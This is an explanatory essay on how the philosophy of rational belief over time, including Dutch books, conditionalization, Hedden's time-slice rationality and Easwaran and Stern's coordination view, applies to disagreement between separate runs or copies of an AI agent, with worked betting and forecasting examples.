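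Both agents can now follow the rule "cooperate unless a simulation showed someone defecting". If *p* is 0.99, an agent that has seen only cooperation has a credence of 0.01 that its game is real. If the game is real, defecting gains it 2. If it is in a simulation, its defection leads the real agents to defect, so it gets 1 instead of 3. The expected change from defecting is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2, or −1.96, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, the rule works whenever *p* is at least 1/2.

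Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with each round's reward counting *p* times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents act first. The device runs exactly *k* simulations with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*). In that case, the agents that have seen *k* simulations are the real ones, so their choice has the same weight as a choice after *k* earlier rounds of the repeated game.

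The equivalence requires that agents can't tell a simulation from the real game, that only the real actions affect their rewards, and that the device decides independently each time with the same probability. The probability can instead change with depth, as long as the simulations are certain to stop eventually. The result is still a repeated game, but the rounds have different weights.

A known maximum number of simulations can undo the benefit. Suppose *p* is 0.8 for the first three simulations and the device never runs a fourth. The game then has four rounds, with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. (The paper lists 0.8 four times, but these weights fit only three.) Agents that have seen three simulations know that their game is real, so they defect. Those that have seen two expect the agents above them to defect whatever they do, so they defect too. The same reasoning continues down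 to the deepest pair.

Thirding and double halving give the same answer here. By the time agents act, they know how many simulations they have seen, and at most one pair in any sequence has seen that number, so they are not absentminded when they choose. Both rules assign probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) to being *n* levels below the real game. Lewis's form of halving gives a different answer because it favours worlds in which the agent acts fewer times.

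If *p* is high enough, the agents can sustain cooperation or any other achievable outcome that gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Some of these outcomes are unfair, such as one where an agent must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they all hope to gain from it, because each must hand the decision to a program that the device can simulate.

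They illustrate a practical use with Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give to a charity if the other does. Both authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for them, and each gives her a program that chooses an amount after seeing the results of any simulations. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so Cecile can easily make the simulated and real cases look the same. If the programs paid through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, she would also need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

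## Judge whether disagreement between runs is a fault

A ticket pays $1 if a shipment arrives on time. One run of a trading agent buys one for 62 cents, and another run sells one for 55 cents. If both runs trade with the same owner's money, the two payouts cancel whether or not the shipment is late, and the owner loses 7 cents. If the runs work for separate owners, neither owner is certain to lose, because which one gains and which one loses depends on whether the shipment arrives on time.

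Even with a shared purse, the missing 7 cents don't prove that either run made a mistake. The second run may have sold an hour later, after a storm warning. In that case, the agent bought at a reasonable price and sold at a loss after bad news, and nobody could have foreseen the loss when it bought. The owner has more reason to suspect a fault if someone who knew only what the agent knew could have predicted both trades.

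### Why runs differ, and how to tell

| Cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Give both runs the same complete input | The gap disappears |
| Deliberate randomising | Count each action over many runs | The counts match the policy's probabilities |
| Sampling noise | Repeat both runs many times and compare the averages | The averages agree |
| Changed goals | Offer a choice between outcomes with no uncertainty | The runs still choose differently |
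| Incoherent beliefs | Ask about related claims, such as a claim and its negation | The average answers break the rules of probability |

The evidence test works only if "complete input" includes everything a run can read, such as its clock, counter, log and instructions. In the two-cluster example, a run that knows it is the first should have a credence of 0.8 that it is on cluster A, while a run that knows it is the third should have a credence of 0, so their disagreement is not a fault.

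An optimal policy may require runs to differ. If the absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, two decisions will differ 4/9 of the time. In 300 decisions he should continue about 200 times, and the count will usually fall between 184 and 216. A count of either 150 or 300 would mean that he isn't following the policy. At 300, the fault is that the runs all agree, which could happen if the checkpoint contains the random seed.

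Noise is harder to distinguish from error. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) discusses a model from cognitive science in which an agent uses its credence indirectly. It imagines a number of cases, in each of which the claim is true with a probability equal to the credence, and acts on the share in which it is true. Suppose both runs have an underlying credence of 0.585 and imagine 100 cases each. Their answers will differ by 0.07 or more about a third of the time, so one pair of prices at 62 and 55 cents would be unremarkable. But if the owner repeats each run 100 times and the averages still differ by 0.07, noise is an implausible explanation, because it would rarely separate the averages by more than 0.014.

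Noise can also hide a real fault. Zollman and Dorst consider an agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails for the same toss. Without noise, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each side for 75 cents each, collect $1.50 and pay out $1. With noise, the agent sometimes refuses a ticket, so no set of bets is certain to make it lose, although it still loses on average. Their simplest solution is to judge the underlying credences and ignore the noise. This is easier for software than for people, because an operator can restart the same checkpoint hundreds of times and average the answers.

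An owner may still want to reduce noise that looks harmless. Suppose the underlying credence is 0.585, single answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a trader offers to buy tickets at 57 cents and sell them at 60. Each run has about a 38% chance of buying at 60 cents and the same chance of selling at 57. In 29% of pairs, one run buys and the other sells, so if they share a purse, they lose 3 cents for certain. If each run averages 25 independent answers before it trades, less than 1% of pairs make these opposing trades.

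An agent whose goals change between runs can lose money even when all its beliefs are correct. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody, 2019) opens with someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Similarly, one run of an agent could pay to move an account to a new supplier, and the next could pay to move it back. The owner can test whether the runs' goals differ by describing both suppliers fully to each run and asking it to choose. If they choose differently, a change in their instructions may be the cause.

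*Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, by Easwaran and Stern, gives an example of incoherent beliefs. A man is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land safely, though it can't land unless it launches. He would accept $45 in return for paying out $100 if it launches, and he would pay $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if it lands. If he makes both bets, he loses at least $10 whatever happens, because he can collect $100 only if he also owes $100. This is a fault in one person at one moment, so it is also a fault in a single run, whoever owns the run.

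Someone who is 40% confident of a launch and 60% confident of a landing is inconsistent, because a landing can't be more likely than the launch it requires. Yet either credence could be reasonable alone. A pessimist could be 40% confident of a launch and 30% confident of a landing, and an optimist could be 90% and 60% confident. If one run reports only the 40% and another only the 60%, nobody will notice the conflict until someone compares the two reports.

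### Measuring inconsistency in language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) offers a way to quantify such conflicts. Each check pairs a relation between questions with a condition the answers should meet. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The paper measures a violation by *arbitrage*, the gain a trader could guarantee by replacing the inconsistent probabilities with consistent ones.

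One version uses a logarithmic score, which is logarithmic loss with the sign reversed. If one run gives a claim probability *p* and another gives it probability *r*, the guaranteed gain is

−2 ln(√(*pr*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))).

| Two answers to the same question | Gap | Guaranteed gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 and 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 |

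Each of the first two pairs would cost a shared purse 7 cents if the runs traded one ticket at those prices. The second pair is seven times worse by the logarithmic score, because 1% and 8% are very different estimates of the chance that something goes wrong. The ticket loss is the better measure for an agent that makes small bets at fixed stakes, while the logarithmic score is more useful if the agent has to estimate rare failures.

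The paper describes a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which replaces a model's answers with the trader's consistent ones. If two runs answer 0.62 and 0.55, the program replaces both answers with about 0.585. Applying several checks one after another can give the last check too much influence, so the program weights them. The paper's hypothesis was that the repair would work especially well for negation, because negating a claim twice usually gives back nearly the same sentence. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Two runs that both answer 0.585 pass the check even if such shipments arrive on time only 10% of the time. The paper predates the current generation of models, so its method is now more useful than any ranking of the models it tested.

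Runs with similar total scores can still disagree on many questions. The six MemCode runs had totals within 13 correct answers of one another. Suppose each run had an independent 50% chance of answering each of about 100 questions correctly, and the results on the rest of the 1,540 questions never changed. The totals would vary by about this much, yet any two runs would differ on about 50 questions. This is only one possible explanation of the totals, but it shows why a tester should compare runs question by question.

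### How beliefs should change between runs

Two runs at different times may disagree because the agent updates its beliefs badly. The standard rule for updating is *conditionalization*. When an agent learns *E* and nothing else, its new credence in any claim *H* should equal its old credence in *H* given *E*:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*).

Suppose an agent thinks that the first stage of a job has an even chance of success, and that if it succeeds, the job has a 75% chance of finishing on time. Once the first stage has succeeded, the agent's credence that the job will finish on time should be 0.75. If it will instead be 0.65, a bookmaker can exploit the difference with the three bets described in Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*.

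| Bet, in dollars | First stage succeeds, job on time | First stage succeeds, job late | First stage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, before the job | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Second bet, before the job | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Third bet, after the first stage succeeds | −35 | +65 | none |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The agent considers each bet fair at the time, so it will accept all three if the bookmaker adds a cent or two. It doesn't matter whether one run takes them all or a later run takes the third. David Lewis devised the general form of this argument.

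The full *Reflection Principle* requires an agent's credence in *H*, conditional on its later credence in *H* being *n*, to be *n*. The agent's current credence should therefore equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Thirders appear to violate this principle in Sleeping Beauty.

Zollman and Dorst illustrate a violation with an agent that learns when a coin has landed heads but keeps a credence of 0.5 when it has landed tails. An agent could make this mistake if its log records only successes. Suppose a job has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the next run finds a message and becomes certain that the job succeeded, but if it fails, the next run finds no message and its credence stays at 0.5. The average later credence is 0.75, although the agent's current credence is 0.5.

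A bookmaker can first offer the agent a bet that loses it 25 cents if the job succeeds and gains it 25 cents if the job fails. If the next run finds no message, he sells that run a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the job succeeded. The agent loses 25 cents either way. The bookmaker has no unfair advantage, since the run also knows that there is no message and should have inferred that the job failed.

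An owner can check for this kind of mistake without any betting, by averaging the change in the agent's credence in a claim over many jobs. The credence may rise or fall on any one job, but the average change should be zero if the agent's early credences match the actual frequencies and its later runs know everything the earlier ones did. In this example, the credence rises by an average of 0.25. But the test can wrongly suggest a fault if runs lose information or don't know the time, as with the prisoner who has two clocks.

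The argument also assumes that an agent's bets reveal its credences. Zollman and Dorst find that an agent that is unsure of its credences but reliably acts on them can learn them from its actions. Its violation of the Reflection Principle then either disappears once the agent acts or exposes it to a Dutch book, at least if the bookmaker can respond to its actions. If the agent's actions reflect its credences only noisily, the violation may last, and Zollman and Dorst leave open whether that is irrational.

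### When an agent loses information

Both rules have trouble with forgetting. If you are eating cereal now, you can expect to be unsure in ten years what you had for breakfast today, so the Reflection Principle would require you to be unsure now. Hedden notes that philosophers have added an exception for when you expect to become irrational or lose evidence. Every restore from an earlier checkpoint falls under this exception, unless a log preserves what the agent learned after the save.

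Conditionalization has a similar problem, which Hedden illustrates with a case from Frank Arntzenius. A coin toss determines whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of it with a false memory of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you are certain of your route, but once you arrive you would remember mountains whichever way you had come. Your credence that you came by the mountains should therefore fall to 1/2, but conditionalization gives you no reason to lower it, because you have learned nothing new about your route. An agent would be in the same position if its operator had tossed a coin to decide whether to replace its log with a false one.

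### Christensen's shoppers

In 1991, David Christensen objected that Dutch book arguments about beliefs at different times prove too much. Easwaran and Stern retell his example, in which he is shopping with his wife. He thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and she thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker offers each of them a bet that seems fair to them.

| Bet, in dollars | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen's | −3 | +1 |
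| His wife's | +2 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

A husband and wife who bet on their different views about the weather together lose a dollar for certain, but Christensen thinks it is obviously acceptable for them to disagree. If their sure loss doesn't show that they are irrational, then a sure loss from two bets that one person makes at different times doesn't show that the person is irrational either.

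Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that a couple who share a bank account, can talk to each other and keep making such bets are being irrational. The same argument can be made about the two-price example. Both men have a point. It would be strange to require the runs to agree about everything, but an owner would be foolish to let them keep trading this way.

### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Hedden agrees with Christensen about the Dutch books and goes further by comparing two cases. In one, a physicist changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. In the other, physicists at a conference each favour a different interpretation. The physicists at the conference may have different evidence, while the fickle physicist has the same evidence all day. Hedden thinks this explains why only the fickle physicist seems irrational, rather than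 a rule that people must be consistent with themselves but needn't agree with others.

His theory, *time-slice rationality*, holds that what you should believe at a given moment doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other moments. It also holds that, when working out what to believe, you should treat your own past and future beliefs as you would another person's.

Hedden's main argument is about duplication. In his example, a machine scans and destroys a traveller in New York, then builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as either of them. But to know what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe, we only need to know what evidence she has. Conditionalization requires her to update from the traveller's old credences only if the two are the same person, so we would have to settle the question of identity first,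 which Hedden finds implausible. The argument is even more natural for software, because an operator can duplicate an agent at will and has no need to decide which copy is the original.

He also argues that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present state of mind. A past belief that has left no trace is not part of that perspective.

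Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule about what to believe at each moment. He holds that there is a single set of credences an agent with no evidence should have, and that at any time its credences should be those starting credences conditional on all its present evidence. If the agent only gains evidence, its beliefs will change just as conditionalization requires. If it forgets something, it should believe what its remaining evidence supports. Hedden would also replace the Reflection Principle with deference to experts. A run that finds an earlier run's estimate in a log should rely on it if the earlier run probably knew more, just as it would rely on a weather forecaster.

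On this view, it doesn't matter whether the runs that traded at 62 and 55 cents were trading with the same owner's money. If they had the same total evidence, at least one fell short of ideal rationality, even if they belong to rival firms. If their evidence differed, both may be fully rational, even though their owner lost money.

Many philosophers reject a single rational starting point because they think reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This dispute matters less for copies of one program. They share a starting point, whether or not it is the only rational one, so the same input should lead to the same beliefs apart from noise. The dispute becomes relevant when an operator replaces the model between runs.

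Hedden compares the sure loss in a Dutch book to a prisoner's dilemma between two selves. Each does what it judges best, and together they do badly. He admits that two prisoners don't care about each other, whereas your earlier and later selves usually want the same things. He thinks this makes no difference, because the two selves still disagree about how to get what they want. This reply is the least convincing part of his case for runs that share funds and can talk to each other, since they could compare estimates before either one trades.

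### Objections to time-slice rationality

*A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski 2016) compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow is not moving at any single instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Likewise, even if what you should believe at each moment depends only on that moment, reasoning is a process that takes time, and you can do it well or badly.

In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie breaks all her promises except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You start to conclude that she will come, but you forget the date just as you finish. Your evidence now suggests that she won't. Podgorski thinks it was still rational to form the belief that she will, because your evidence supported it while you were reasoning. A language model could be in this position if the oldest part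 of its input dropped out just as it finished an answer.

In another example, one person receives some evidence and starts to reason, but lightning strikes halfway through and makes her forget it. Elsewhere, lightning leaves another person's brain in exactly the state the first person's would have been in, and she completes the reasoning. Podgorski denies that anyone reasoned well, even though the two halves together look like one good piece of reasoning, because the evidence never led anyone to the conclusion. He cares whether one mental state causes the next, which also gives him an answer to the duplication argument. Both duplicates have the right causal connection to the traveller, so the norms can apply without our deciding who is identical to whom.

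Someone judging an agent should examine how a run reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Two runs can produce the same figure even though only one has the right causal connection to the earlier work, for example when one resumes halfway through a calculation from a proper checkpoint and the other happens to match it after a corrupted restore.

*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises a problem for Hedden's replacement rule. Suppose it seems to an agent at noon that a server is working and at one o'clock that it isn't. If the agent still remembers noon, its total evidence appears to contain both a claim and its negation, and it can't condition its credences on a contradiction. A log can avoid the simplest version of this problem by recording that the noon check reported a working server, which doesn't conflict with a later report of a failure.

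The same paper discusses an alternative from Meacham. A run updates each set of credences that its earlier self may have had on the new evidence, then averages the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each set is. For example, suppose a restored run thinks there is a 70% chance that its earlier credences would now give a claim 0.8 and a 30% chance that they would give it 0.4. Its credence in the claim should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68. The paper argues that this method resembles conditionalization too loosely to replace it. The method may still be useful for a run that has inherited an ambiguous summary.

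*Unfinished plans.* *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rational agents need at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of their partial plans. Suppose an agent plans to move a database this month but doesn't set a day. Each daily run can reasonably leave the move until tomorrow, so the month can end with the database unmoved even though no single run made an obvious mistake. *Rationality, time and normativity* (Döring and Eker, 2017) also criticizes time-slice rationality. Hedden answered both papers in *Replies to Döring and Eker, Snedegar and Lenman* (2017).

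Doody's explanation of why changes of mind look irrational doesn't depend on who is right. In the first of his two game shows, you put a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, then decide you would rather ski and take the other box. In the second, you know only that your preferred holiday is five times as likely to be in box B as in box A. You put the voucher in B, learn that the holiday is in A, and take A. You give up $50 in both shows, but your choice looks foolish only in the first.

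Doody's explanation is that people want to tell flattering stories about themselves. In the first show, you could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday, but in the second, nothing could have hidden your bad luck. His explanation is about human psychology, but it is also a reason for anyone who reads an agent's logs to be careful, because a reversal may look foolish even if it was reasonable to expect at the start that the agent wouldn't change its mind.

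### What the theory implies for a run's location

In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes (2020) argues that people who accept Hedden's theory should also accept that purely self-locating information is never evidence about what the world is like. On this view, a run in the two-cluster example that learns it is the first should keep its credence of 0.8 that it is on cluster A, as double halving requires.

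Builes considers an objection from Michael Titelbaum. Suppose the researchers in Sleeping Beauty also toss a coin on Tuesday that doesn't affect the experiment. If Beauty is a double halver, she wakes with credence 1/2 that Monday's coin lands heads, in which case today is Monday and today's coin lands heads. She also has credence 1/4 that today is Tuesday, and Tuesday's coin has an even chance of landing heads, which adds 1/8. Her credence that today's coin lands heads is therefore 5/8, although both coins are fair. Builes grants that this is a serious problem for those who adopt double halving to match their credences to known chances. He thinks it matters less for a time-slice theorist, because "today's coin lands heads" is itself a claim about where Beauty is in time.

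He also describes a series of cases that starts with one where Tuesday's Beauty is clearly the same person as Monday's and ends with one where she clearly isn't. A rule for credence that depends on personal identity gives no clear answer for the cases in the middle. An operator who retrains an agent a little after each run would create a similar series, so Builes's view has the advantage of not needing to settle questions of identity.

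A double halver who reasons causally still accepts Hitchcock's losing bets, but a time-slice theorist needn't count this against her beliefs.

### Shared goals and the ability to coordinate

Easwaran and Stern take a position between Christensen and his critics. They argue that beliefs should fit together when those who hold them can coordinate and share a goal that the beliefs affect. They apply the same condition to the beliefs of several people and to those of one person at several times.

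The example of Christensen's couple shows why both conditions matter. In the car park, their opinions about rain don't affect anything they are doing together, so they can disagree. Inside the shop, they are buying food for one dinner. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a joint to roast, they have wasted money and may end up with a dinner that doesn't go together, so they should talk before buying anything.

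The paper's political examples show that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Paul and Mitch belong to the same party, and their opposite bets on the stock market are certain to lose it a point in the polls, so they should have coordinated. Nancy belongs to the other party and may be pleased if Paul's side loses. Sheldon, a billionaire donor, supports Paul's party, but the law forbids them to coordinate. Copies of one agent can be in any of these positions.

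| Arrangement | Easwaran and Stern's parallel | Are prices of 62 and 55 cents a joint fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One purse, and the copies can see each other's orders | Paul and Mitch | Yes |
| Separate owners with opposed interests | Paul and Nancy | No |
| One purse, but the copies can't communicate | Paul and Sheldon | No, though the design may be at fault |

Identical code is not a factor in the table. Two different models trading from one account have more reason to agree than two copies of the same model working for competitors. This also answers Hedden's challenge to explain why a person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together. They should fit together when the person has lasting goals and a working memory, not simply because they belong to the same person.

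The last row depends on what "able to coordinate" means, which Easwaran and Stern acknowledge is ambiguous. Someone who drank too much to remember last night can't match his beliefs to the ones he had then. But he could have drunk less, so in another sense his earlier and later selves together could have avoided the problem. If an operator restarts an agent from a checkpoint without providing a log, neither run can do anything about the conflict. The operator is to blame, because the operator could have provided one.

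Both conditions are matters of degree. If one run buys at 62 cents and the other sells at 55 in 5% of pairs, the average loss is 0.35 cents per pair, so a ledger that would prevent it isn't worth 1 cent per pair. If this happens in 20% of pairs, the average loss is 1.4 cents and the ledger is worth having.

Easwaran and Stern argue that the members of a group need shared credences, not just a shared plan of action, because the group doesn't know in advance which choices they will face. They need to agree on what ratio of gain to loss is worth accepting, and a credence provides that. This is a good argument for giving runs the same credences when an agent's tasks are open-ended. For an agent that only buys one kind of ticket, a fixed price limit is simpler and works just as well.

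A similar argument applies to accuracy. Under squared error, credences of 0.62 and 0.55 that the shipment will be on time give a total penalty of 0.3469 if it is on time and 0.6869 if it is late. If both runs moved to 0.585, the totals would be 0.3445 and 0.6845, which are lower in both cases. An owner who cares about total accuracy therefore has a reason to bring the runs' credences together, although the gain here is tiny.

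It is better to collect independent estimates before the runs see each other's answers, because agreement reached by copying doesn't reduce error. If five runs make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.022. If four of the runs instead copy the fifth's answer, all five agree but keep its full error. Easwaran and Stern mention that other philosophers have defended diversity of opinion within groups as a way to discover the truth.

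A run may also belong to two groups that need it to hold different beliefs. Easwaran and Stern give the example of Angela, a chemist, churchgoer and party leader whose three communities disagree. She can hold steady beliefs and fit imperfectly with each group, or adjust to each in turn and be less consistent herself. They offer no general rule for choosing, but suggest that she can treat a temporary belief as a supposition and say so if asked. An agent can do the same by logging "50%, assumed for joint planning" separately from its own estimate of 62%, so that a later run doesn't mistake the assumption for a finding.

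### Does a later run have to keep to the plan?

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, at each later decision, it still wants to carry out the plan that was best at the start. In a blog post, DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue that rationality doesn't require this. On this view, you now and you later are two decision-makers who mostly share the same values but have different evidence. Your later self chooses a single action, not a sequence, and should choose the one that looks best given its own values and evidence. If the two choices together lead to a guaranteed loss, neither self fully controlled the result.

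DiGiovanni tests this on the problem of the two transparent boxes. Beforehand, you want your later self to take only the box that may hold $1 million, but once you can see inside, taking both gives you $1,000 more. He accepts that you should bind your later self if you can, but he denies that forming an intention is enough. In his view, an intention doesn't oblige your later self to follow it, just as announcing that you support a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow that norm.

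Defenders of dynamic consistency answer that the later self is really choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni replies that this policy earns the most only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes. The later self does know, so the defenders are assuming what they need to prove.

DiGiovanni gives a similar reply to a question from Joe Carlsmith about a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue the traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach the city. Carlsmith points out that the traveller would be willing to rig a bomb to go off if he didn't pay, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni imagines that the traveller's mother meets them in the city instead. She cares about her child's survival as much as the traveller does, but the rescue has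 already happened and the driver is harmless, so she has no clear reason to pay him.

For software, the best reply is that the designer chooses how all the runs will behave before knowing what any of them will see. The point of view that DiGiovanni considers out of date is therefore the designer's current one. The designer can also write the policy into the program instead of only intending to follow it. DiGiovanni would probably agree with much of this, because he accepts that it may be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that you should keep to such policies. An owner may therefore want dynamic consistency in a product, even if no run is irrational without it.

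His argument is also weaker when runs know the same things, because it relies on the later self having evidence that the earlier one lacked. Two copies that start from one checkpoint with the same input have the same evidence, so neither can defend a conflicting trade by pointing to what it alone has seen. If they also share a purse, they have the same values too, and a policy that makes them trade against each other is bad from both points of view.

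The reply doesn't cover every case. DiGiovanni objects that people use these arguments even when there was never an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. A designer nearly always exists before the first run, but its goals may differ from those of the runs. The copy that has to pay $20 from its own account for a licence can accept that its designer had good reason to make it pay. But if the designer didn't make it pay, the designer's reason doesn't give the copy any motive of its own to pay now.
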